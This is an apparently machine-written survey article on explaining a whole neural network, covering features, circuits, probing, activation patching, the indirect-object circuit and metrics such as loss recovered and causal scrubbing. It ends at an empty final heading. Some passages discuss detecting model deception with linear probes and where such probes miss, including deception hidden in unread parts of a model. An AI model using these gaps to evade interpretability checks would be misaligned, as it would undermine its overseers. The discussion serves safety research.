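# Comprehensive interpretability: explaining a whole neural network rather than chosen parts of it

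## What it would mean to explain a whole network

Comprehensive interpretability is the goal of explaining all the information a neural network represents, all the computations it carries out, and how these fit together. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its outputs by examining its internals. Researchers in that branch usually pick one behaviour, or one representation that might be present, and look for the mechanisms behind it. Comprehensive interpretability would also cover the mechanisms that researchers did not think to look for. Nobody has achieved this for a large language model, and researchers do not agree on what would count as success.

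Neural networks need explaining because of how developers make them. Developers write a training procedure that uses a great deal of data to set the numbers that determine what the network does. They therefore specify "how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

### The network as a graph

A network's weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they vary with the input. A computation graph shows the network as operations and the values passed between them, from input to output.

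Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a very small example in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they trained small networks to compute absolute values. For each input number *x*, the trained network had two neurons. One computes ReLU(*x*) and the other ReLU(−*x*), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and the output is their sum. The weights into the neurons are 1 and −1, and the weights out are both 1. If the input is −3, the activations are 0 and 3, and the output is 3. The graph has four nodes (an input, two neurons and a sum), and "it computes the absolute value" is a complete explanation of it.

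A large language model is a graph of the same general kind, with billions of weights. It takes a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all such models use a design called the transformer. Each token starts out as a vector, that is, a long list of numbers, and the vector then passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It adds to it, in two steps:

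$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here *h* is the residual stream, the set of running vectors, one for each token, and ℓ is the layer number. The attention step (Attn) moves information between tokens, using several attention heads in parallel. Each head scores how relevant the other positions in the text are to the current one, turns the scores into proportions, and adds a mixture of information from those positions in those proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear operation such as ReLU to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons.

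Each step only adds to the vector, so at any layer it equals the starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP steps have written so far. Barez and colleagues describe this as central to mechanistic work because it lets a researcher split the computation into contributions from separate components. But these contributions are not independent, since what an MLP in layer 20 adds depends on what the previous nineteen layers added.

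### Features, circuits, ablation and superposition

A language model performs too many multiplications to follow one at a time, so researchers hope to find larger units that mean something. A feature is one thing that a network represents internally, such as "this text is French". In the simplest case, a feature is a single neuron. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. When a researcher changes the activation by hand, the model's output shifts towards or away from blue-related things. This effect on the output matters because a neuron could track the word "blue" without the rest of the network using it.

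Published definitions go further than this working one, and they differ. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a human would recognise them. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as whatever a hypothetical, sufficiently large model would represent with a dedicated neuron. They also advised against settling on a definition too early. Two researchers asked to find "all the features" of the same network would therefore produce different lists if they used different definitions.

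A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out some computation. In graph terms, it is a subgraph, a selection of nodes and the arrows between them. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that completes repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the pair raises the probability of "B". At each position, the first head records which token came just before. When "A" appears again, the second head, called an induction head, attends to the position whose recorded previous token is "A" and copies the token there, "B", forward as the prediction.

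Researchers usually check such an explanation by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the network and seeing what changes. Suppose they replace the first head's output with zeros. If the explanation is right, the second head has no record to match against, and the model should get worse at predicting "B" but at little else. If nothing changes, either the explanation is wrong or some other part of the network does the same job.

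Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars, which makes a whole network harder to explain. If each neuron represented one feature, Bereska and Gavves remark, comprehensive interpretability would be as tractable as characterising all the neurons and their connections. A leading explanation for these mixed responses, still a hypothesis for large language models, is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations.

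Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a toy network to encode five features in two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, with some interference.

A geometric example shows why rarity matters. Suppose five features are represented by arrows of length 1, spaced evenly in a plane so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. Projecting the current activation onto a feature's arrow gives a reading of how active that feature is. If only feature 1 is active, its own reading is 1, and each of its neighbours has a false reading of about 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the false readings. But if features 1 and 3 are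 active together, their sum points exactly along the arrow of feature 2. After the same correction, feature 2 appears weakly active and features 1 and 3 appear absent. This kind of storage therefore works well only if such coincidences are rare.

Computation can overlap too. The absolute-value network needs two neurons for each number if it keeps them separate, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 numbers. When Elhage and colleagues gave such a network 100 sparse inputs, it handled more of them than it had neurons because some neurons took part in several calculations. Examining those neurons one by one would give a muddled picture of what each is for.

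### Sharkey's definition and its relatives

The term "comprehensive interpretability", as used here, comes from a short essay that the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey posted in May 2023. It means the ability to identify all the representations and circuits in a network and to summarise its full computational graph ("whatever that might mean", he added). Sharkey distinguished "applied" research, which uses existing methods to find particular things in particular networks, from "fundamental" research, which looks for better ways to think about the structure that networks learn. Existing methods, he observed, could find representations that someone was looking for or describe how a chosen behaviour came about, but they could not cover a whole network. He wanted comprehensive interpretability because he thought only such coverage would give reasonable confidence about whether a model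 contains dangerous representations or circuits, and he suspected that most of the safety benefit would arrive only near full coverage.

The aside deserves to be taken seriously, and so does the word "or", because a list of every representation and a summary of the whole graph are different products. A catalogue of ten million correctly labelled features does not summarise the network, while a good two-page account of how a model works might leave nearly all of its features unnamed. Sharkey offered three similar terms from other researchers, and their original statements also describe different goals.

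"Enumerative safety" is the idea closest to a catalogue. It comes from the strategy section of *Toy Models of Superposition*, though the label came later. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, argued there that being able to go through all of a model's features would be a powerful tool for showing that it will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. In the simpler version given in *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), a model is safe if all its component features are safe, and unsafe if any of them is harmful or of unknown behaviour. *Toy Models of Superposition* is more careful. A model that knows about the world has to represent unpleasant things, including deception, so it should be expected to have deception features. The safety claim should be that these features take no part in certain circuits. Despite its name, enumerative safety therefore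 also depends on how the features connect.

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses "worst-case inspection transparency" to mean being able to answer questions about an entire model, of the form "does X exist in the model anywhere?" In the best case, by contrast, a researcher picks a piece of the model and works out what it does. "Inspection" means examining the finished model rather than following its training. The fourth of the scheme's eight levels requires reliable answers to these whole-model questions for any normally trained model that is not actively trying to evade the tools. This includes questions about properties that people can recognise only when they see them. Unlike Sharkey's definition, it does not require anyone to have understood everything in the model. Hubinger allows that researchers could reach this level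 by understanding every piece in turn, but he expects it to be easier to train models to be transparent in the first place.

*Subsets and quotients in interpretability* (Erik Jenner, 2022) starts from the observation that a network's whole computational graph might be too big to understand, so any explanation has to leave something out. One option is to explain a subset of the network exactly, such as a single circuit. A chapter of a book is a subset in this sense, since it gives every word of one part and leaves the rest open. The other option, "quotient interpretability", is to describe roughly how all of the network's modules work together without knowing what goes on inside each. This is like a summary, which covers the whole book but leaves the exact wording open. In mathematics, a quotient treats many things that differ in detail as the same.

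Jenner sketches a formal version. If the network computes a function *f* from inputs *X* to outputs *Y*, a subset explanation tends to give *f* restricted to some of the inputs. A quotient explanation tends to give *f* followed by a map that groups similar outputs together. This predicts certain properties of the output for many inputs, but the exact output for none. The description must still concern the algorithm the network uses, so a simpler function that only imitates its outputs does not qualify. Of the three ideas, this one departs furthest from Sharkey's first wish, because a quotient deliberately leaves out most of the parts. Subset and quotient explanations become the same thing as the subset grows towards the whole network and the quotient becomes finer.

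Researchers now usually call this goal "ambitious interpretability". Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defines it as fully understanding how neural networks work. Barez and colleagues treat it as one of six research orientations, alongside a "pragmatic" one that judges interpretability by its usefulness on particular safety tasks. The newer name usefully signals that the goal is hard, but it doesn't define the goal any more precisely.

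### A complete description that nobody can read

In one sense, a network's weights and order of operations are already a complete explanation of it, because anyone who has them can, with enough patience, work out exactly what the network will do on any input. But someone who read through them would still not know whether the model could recognise French, let alone whether it would lie.

Running the network on examples does not fully explain it either, because there are too many possible activations to check. A hundred neurons that are each either on or off can take more than 10<sup>30</sup> different patterns, and a language model has millions of neurons with continuous values. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) says features matter so much because the space of activations is too large to explore, and the only hope is to break it into pieces that people can reason about independently.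 Explaining the whole network therefore requires a summary, and researchers assume that a good one exists. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the guiding belief of mechanistic interpretability is that networks have a mechanistic description humans can understand.

The ambition comes apart into four demands, and a method can do well on one while failing another.

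The first is a list of every feature, or every instance of whatever the right unit turns out to be, including those that no researcher would have guessed. If superposition is widespread, this list is hard to make, because the parts do not correspond to individual components of the network's architecture.

A list of parts also needs an account of how they interact, because the same feature can be harmless or alarming depending only on its connections. In the deception example, a model has to represent lying to follow the plot of a detective story, but the same feature would be alarming if it fed into the computation that chooses what the model tells its user.

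Explaining a whole network also requires assurance that nothing important is missing. People who worry about safety want to say things like "this model will never manipulate us", but Olah points out that such claims are rare in machine learning, which measures averages over some collection of inputs. "Never" also covers inputs that nobody has tried. Even a long list of parts is not evidence that the list is complete. Hubinger adds that deception might lie in the part of a model that researchers cannot yet read, or in high-level interactions among parts they can, so the assurance has to extend to the account of interactions as well. Any real explanation will leave some of the network unexplained, and someone has to decide how to measure that remainder and how large it can be before it matters.

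Finally, the description must be much shorter than the network, since the weights already describe it completely. This conflicts with the other demands, because searching harder for missing parts makes the list longer, and every exception recorded in the account of interactions makes it less of a summary. Olah concedes that there may be too many features to understand, but hopes they will be organised, since even a vast database is intelligible if it has a clear structure. Some language models, for example, appear to have neurons for "token X in language Y". A reader who knows that pattern needs two variables and a rule rather than a separate entry for every word in every language. Olah calls the whole programme extremely speculative, and no one knows how many of a large model's features fall into such families.

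## What targeted methods find and what they leave out

Most of what researchers know about the inside of language models comes from targeted work, which starts from a chosen concept or behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) contrasts the concept-first approach with reverse engineering, in which researchers first split the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does. In targeted work, researchers usually use probes to find concepts and activation patching to study behaviours.

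### Probing for a chosen concept

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts whether some concept is present. To build one for deception, a researcher first settles on a version of the concept that can yield data, such as answers the model gives when instructed to lie. They label each example honest or deceptive, pick a layer and a token position, and record the activation vector *h* there for every example. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds a list of weights *w* and a number *b* such that

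$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones. The language model itself stays as it was. If the probe also works on examples left out of the fit, the activations at that point contained information that separates the two groups, in a form that a weighted sum can read off.

Each step limits what the method can find. Choosing a concept excludes all the others, choosing a layer and position excludes information held elsewhere, and a weighted sum misses anything encoded nonlinearly. The labels cause the most trouble, because the probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be the concept the researcher intended. In *Rift* (2026), a probe fitted to a small Qwen model's lies about geography also perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, the lies in all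 three subjects came from the same prompt template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template rather than lying in general.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that one such choice, the pair of contrasting instructions used to produce the training data, accounted for 70.6% of the variance in how well its deception probes performed. Even a probe that works well detects only a correlation, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, so the rest of the network may not use the information the probe picks up.

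### Finding a circuit by patching

Circuit discovery starts from a behaviour, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researcher writes a set of such prompts, pairs each with a corrupted version that lacks the crucial information (here, one with three unrelated names), and chooses a measure of success. A common measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities.

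Activation patching then takes three runs of the model, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The first processes the clean prompt and the second the corrupted one, and the researcher saves the activations. In the third, the model processes the clean prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run and lets everything downstream recompute. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the component's importance as

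$$S(e) = Y\big(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

where *Y* is the success measure, *x* the clean prompt and *M<sub>e</sub>* the activation of component *e*. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1.5 when a head receives its corrupted value, that head scores −2. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, restoring a clean value in a corrupted run, which tests whether the component is sufficient rather than necessary.

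The last step is pruning. Automated methods such as ACDC (2023) go through the connections between components, called edges, and delete those that barely change the success measure when patched. The remaining edges form the circuit. Scoring every edge exactly is slow. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 32,491 edges when the graph separates the different inputs to each attention head, so two runs per edge on a thousand prompts would take about 65 million runs. Attribution patching instead estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the success measure. It scores all the edges at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair.

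*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists eight choices that an analyst makes: the search objective, the ablation method, the corrupted data, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant, the random seed and the size of the units. Several of these choices rule out certain findings in advance. If the metric is the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John", a component that raises both equally scores zero. If both prompts in a pair call for a name, patching between them will not reveal what makes the model predict a name. A search over whole attention heads cannot isolate part of a head.

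### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example of this approach is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small does the Mary-and-John task, known as indirect object identification. Over 100,000 examples built from 15 sentence templates, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

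Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, a variant that swaps a head's output only along chosen routes, to separate the head's direct effects from those that pass through other heads. They found three heads in the late layers that directly raised the model's score for "Mary". These "name movers" attend to a name and copy it. When the researchers passed names through these heads' copying weights, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

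The name movers attend to Mary rather than John because four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) turn their attention away from John. The S-inhibition heads do this mostly by passing on the position where John's name first appeared, and less by passing on the name itself. Replacing the name information with a random name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, while inverting the position information lowered it to −0.99, so that the model preferred the wrong name. The S-inhibition heads depend on three duplicate-token heads and four induction heads, which detect the repeated name. Two previous-token heads feed the induction heads. The induction mechanism can complete repeated patterns, but here its output points to a position. Two "negative name movers" push against the correct answer, perhaps to guard against confident mistakes. Eight "backup name movers" bring the total to 26 of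 the model's 144 heads.

The paper also set out three tests that a circuit should pass. Let *M* be the full model, and let *F(C)* be the average logit difference when only the circuit *C* runs normally and every other head is fixed at its average value over sentences with three unrelated names.

Faithfulness measures whether the circuit does the task about as well as the model. The gap |*F(M)* − *F(C)*| was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the performance. A circuit can score well on this test even with parts missing. A cut-down version without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1.

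Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model stay alike when both lose the same parts. For every subset *K* of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the job. An account of just one would be perfectly faithful, but deleting that one would leave the account with nothing and the model working as before. Wang and colleagues could not try every subset. Random deletions and deletions of whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a search for the worst case found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original effect. Those subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. By its own hardest test, then, the circuit was incomplete.

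A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. For each of the 26 heads, the researchers found a set of other heads such that, with that set removed, removing the head too changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

The account also left a large gap by not explaining the MLP layers, and none of the three tests could detect it because the experiments left all those layers running. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore do the task only with the help of layers that nobody had explained.

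Even if the completeness gap had been zero for every subset, the circuit would have been complete only for *F*, the average difference between two scores on sentences from 15 templates. GPT-2 small gave "Mary" a probability of only 49% on average, and *F* doesn't measure where the rest of the probability goes. It also doesn't measure what the same heads do on other text. On repeated strings of random tokens, most of the name movers, regular and backup, also wrote in the direction of the next token, so "moves names" describes only the part of their behavior seen on this task.

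The explanation did not fully cover even slightly different sentences. Because the model relies on detecting duplicates, Wang and colleagues predicted that adding a sentence that repeated Mary's name ("Mary had a good day") would make it prefer John more often. It then preferred John 23% of the time, up from under 1%. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that never occurs in the original data and that the circuit account does not cover.

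### Backups or counterweights?

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because, to their surprise, backup heads took over. Researchers call this self-repair, and it is a problem for any method that measures a part's importance by removing it.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the same circuit. In their version, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Gong, Lu and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, the same gradient and the same lack of effect when ablated alone. They therefore measured each head's ablation effect with the main heads present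 and again with them removed, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. This ranked a backup above a non-backup 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. The main heads must already be known, so the method can extend a known circuit but not find an unknown one.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on at all. In their view the "backups" are counterweights that oppose the main signal all the time, and ablation releases them. They turned the signal in the main component up and down by a dose λ, where 1 is the untouched model, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. A downstream part's contribution then followed a straight line:

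$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A part with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the untouched model and +1 once the signal is removed. Someone who measured it only after an ablation would conclude that a backup had become active. The linear relationship held for 68 of 81 directions in four models on a true-or-false task, and for seven of the ten testable indirect-object heads, all of them counterweights.

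Seven heads in one small model are too little evidence to decide between the two accounts, and each could be true of different heads. The difference matters to anyone trying to list a network's parts. Counterweights are active, so a careful survey of the intact model could find them, whereas truly dormant parts would show up only after the right other parts had been removed. On either account, removing components one at a time gives the wrong answer about what they do.

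The same is true of models other than GPT-2 small. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied six models on the same task and found a small set of directions carrying the answer at each of two places in the sentence. In five of the models, removing either set alone left much of the ability intact, but removing both brought performance close to chance.

### Circuits share parts

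Evidence suggests that the circuits for different tasks overlap heavily, at least when the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers. This complicates any attempt to explain a whole network by collecting circuits one task at a time until nothing is left over.

In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that the indirect-object circuit shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects, and took this as a sign of common computational steps. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether such sharing is specific to similar tasks. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, then tested every task with each circuit ablated. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second discovery method.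 Addition was the exception, since ablating the parts found only in its circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on sums and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

Much of the overlap is in MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues had left unexplained. Of the 17 components common to all six circuits in one Llama model, 14 were MLPs. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found that every circuit it examined included every MLP. The results for attention heads are more mixed. *K-MSHC* (2025) reports that the strongest heads in a Gemma model overlapped little between tasks, and *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that heads reused across tasks often produce different outputs for each. A collection of task circuits would therefore contain the same components repeatedly, each time with a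 partial description of what they do.

Smaller units ease this problem, but the circuits they produce vary more from one example to the next. When Li and Subramani used individual MLP neurons, destroying a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than destroying another task's circuit did. But typically only about 4% of the neurons in an example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples, compared with 89% for whole components. Preliminary results with features from sparse autoencoders were similar to those for neurons.

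### The circuit depends on the data and the analyst

Researchers disagree about how much a circuit changes when the prompts change. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a separate circuit for each prompt. On a grammar task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group shared almost no edges with those from the other. Circuits for the indirect-object task also differed between templates. Because people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for even one task. Models trained to have sparse weights did not clearly avoid the problem.

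Méloux and colleagues found a milder effect from rewording prompts. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. Average overlap was 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts and 0.56 when they resampled them, repeating some and leaving out others. One team compared single-prompt circuits and the other compared circuits averaged over a dataset, and averaging may well hide differences between templates. The analyst's settings could matter more than rewording or resampling. In one Llama model, a change of settings produced a circuit that overlapped by only 0.09 with the typical one for the same task. Similarly, Li and Subramani found that the circuits their two discovery methods produced for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than the circuits one of those methods produced for two different tasks (0.56).

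Circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits looked distinct, but each also worked on the other word groups, and a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. The same tests detected a real difference in small networks trained to follow two separate rules. Low overlap, including the low overlap between templates, is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms. A discovery method may also return only one of several interchangeable circuits, and exhaustive searches in toy models have confirmed that this can happen. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports that circuits still agree with one another more than random selections of the same size do, so they carry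 some information. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes running the search under many settings and trusting the edges that recur.

Two networks with the same architecture and training recipe can use different circuits for the same task, so each may have to be explained from scratch. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. One of the resulting networks carried the answer to a task in a single attention head and another needed five, with accuracies of 99% and 97% respectively.

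### Concepts that nobody looked for

A probe measures only one concept because it reduces an activation vector *h* to a single number, *w·h*. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have 768 entries, so they can change in any of the 767 dimensions at right angles to *w* without affecting the reading. A deception probe may therefore detect nothing even if the model has many other representations that its developers would find alarming but haven't thought to look for.

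Targeted methods can leave gaps even within a single concept. Natarajan and colleagues found that one general-purpose deception probe improved on the baseline by 0.032, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. A developer who anticipates only one type of deception is therefore poorly protected against the others.

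*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes tasks where concepts are inputs, known beforehand, from tasks where they are outputs. Probes and patching need a concept or behaviour as an input. Researchers can repeat them with more concepts, but people still choose what to check, and the methods don't measure how much of the network they have covered.

### When a targeted answer is enough

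Many questions are about a concept that is already known. A company checking whether its model is following a particular hidden instruction doesn't need a catalogue of everything else the model represents. Targeted methods also tend to work better for such questions. *Position* defends sparse autoencoders as a way to discover unknown concepts but grants that they do worse than simpler baselines on known ones. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should define the threats they care about and match a probe to each.

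Targeted claims are also specific enough to fail a test. He et al. predicted how many interventions it would take to certify statements such as "at most three heads are enough to carry the answer", with a fixed limit on the chance of certifying a false one. They then tried the method on seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Of 223 claims about circuits, 220 passed, and about nine in ten did so with a number of interventions in the predicted range. Simple estimates from 100 prompts were less reliable, making false claims near the threshold look true 38% of the time. No one can yet write a comparable test for the claim "we have explained this network", because that would require a way to measure how much of the network an explanation covers.

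## How to measure how much has been explained

A useful measure of coverage would rise as researchers explain more of a network, and they would have no easier way to raise it. No existing measure fully meets the second condition. To compute most of them, researchers replace part of the network with their explanation of it, run the modified network, and measure how much worse it performs.

### Loss recovered

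For language models, the usual measure of damage is cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for the right token, while guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out a common procedure. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. To test one, the researchers ran a language model over 1,000 new texts of 128 tokens each, once untouched, once with all the activations at one layer set to zero, and once with the autoencoder's version in their place. The score is

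$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the original loss is 2.7, zeroing the layer raises it to 10, and substituting the explanation gives 3.0. The explanation recovers 7.0 of the 7.3 increase in loss, so its score is 96%.

Most of that 96% comes from the choice of baseline. Zeroing the residual stream partway through a model destroys nearly all the information it has computed about the text, so almost any substitute looks good by comparison. With a gentler baseline loss of 4.0, the same explanation would score 77%. Barez and colleagues list the average activation and random noise that matches the layer's statistics as alternatives to zeros. Two papers that use different baselines can report the same percentage for very different results, and a reader can't recover the losses from the percentage alone.

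Something can also score well on this measure without being an explanation. For example, a weaker language model with a loss of 3.3 would score 92% as a substitute for the original, but it wouldn't help anyone understand how the original works.

### Pretraining compute recovered

The missing 4% in the example is a bigger gap than it looks, because the last small reductions in loss take up most of a model's training. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed measuring how much pretraining compute (the compute used in the long initial training on text) it would take to train a language model as good as the explained version. When they inserted their largest autoencoder into one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4, it scored 98.2% against zero ablation, but the resulting model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining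 compute.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, read the answer off the original model's own training curve:

$$\text{pretraining compute recovered} = \frac{C(L_{\text{explained}})}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

Here *C*(*L*) is the compute the model had used when its loss reached *L*. The small four-layer model finished training with a loss of 2.71. The table lists other losses on its training curve and what the corresponding loss-recovered scores would be if zero ablation gave a loss of 10, as in the example.

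| Loss of the explained version | Loss recovered | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| 2.84 | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| 2.99 | 96.2% | 9.4% |
| 3.02 | 95.7% | 8.0% |

For this model, an explanation with a loss of 3.0 would recover about 9% of the compute. Even a loss 0.01 above the model's would leave nearly a fifth of the compute unrecovered.

Lucius Bushnaq has argued that conventional scores mislead readers about scale. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, but a linear scale treats them as equal. An explanation that captures only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might raise the loss by a fraction of a unit. Other researchers largely agreed about the zero baseline. Their main objection was that converting a loss into compute requires knowing how smaller or less-trained models perform, and precise curves are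 expensive to obtain. Some preferred to report the plain increase in loss. Others replied that a sparse autoencoder could be useful for a particular task even if inserting it lost the benefit of most of the training compute.

The two versions of the measure can also give different scores. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss quickly. A separate, shorter run could therefore reach a given loss with less compute than the original run needed, so using the original training curve tends to give a more favourable score. Bushnaq and colleagues add that comparisons between models assume both used their compute about equally efficiently, and that few papers report the measure.

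Neither kind of score measures whether anyone understands the substitute. A neuron-for-neuron copy of the layer would score 100% on both. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could keep an entry for every possible activation, which would be perfectly accurate but uninformative.

In a stricter proposed test, researchers would write down what each feature responds to, predict its activations from that description alone, and substitute the predictions into the model. This would penalise descriptions that are too broad. For example, one feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" had scored well on an earlier test, which mostly checked whether a description covered the cases where the feature was active. Predictions based on that description would also activate the feature at every other "stop", which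 would increase the model's loss.

### Causal scrubbing

A substitute can produce the same outputs as the network but compute them differently. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test claims about how the network computes its outputs. Researchers write their hypothesis as a small graph and match each node to a part of the network. They then replace the network's activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right.

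For example, a network might receive three numbers and output whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that activation A records whether the first number is greater than 3, B records the same for the second, and D combines the two. The third number and another activation, C, are supposed to be irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, A's values on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable, because both first numbers are greater than 3, but B's values should not be, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's value can be replaced with its value on any other input.

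The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each node in the hypothesis, it picks a random input from the dataset that gives that node the same value as the current input, then does the same for everything further upstream. Parts that the hypothesis leaves out get values from random inputs. All these replacements happen in the same run. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should stay the same. Redwood Research preferred values from other inputs to zeros or averages. Values from other inputs are like those the rest of the network normally receives but carry no relevant information about the current input, whereas an average may be a value the network never produces.

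The researchers tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They hypothesized that two attention heads checked whether the string began with an opening parenthesis and had equal numbers of each kind, while a third checked that no parenthesis closed before it opened. On their scale, 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers. The hypothesis scored 88% when it included details of how the first two heads got their information, 84% with details about the third head instead, and 72% with both.

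The causal scrubbing score fell as the hypothesis became more specific, because each extra claim allows more replacements. A hypothesis that everything matters would allow none and score 100%. The score therefore means little without knowing how specific the hypothesis is, which causal scrubbing doesn't measure.

This measure can still show that an explanation is too simple. The standard two-head account of how models complete repeated patterns recovered only 35% by this measure in a two-layer language model. The figure rose to 86% after researchers revised the account to let the induction head match three consecutive tokens rather than one and to include several other pathways.

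Passing the test doesn't prove that a hypothesis is right. If two properties always occur together in the data, researchers can mistake a detector of one for a detector of the other without lowering the score. They can also leave out parts that work against a mechanism, like the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, and so overestimate how much of the performance the rest explains. The computation can also be very slow, since in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

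One of the authors later admitted to being confused about what the percentages meant. A score of 50% could mean that an explanation was mostly right with minor omissions, or that it was basically wrong. Partly because of these results, the team stopped working on interpretability a few months later. However, another researcher reported that explanations of small networks for modular arithmetic had held up well under the same kind of test.

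### Compact proofs

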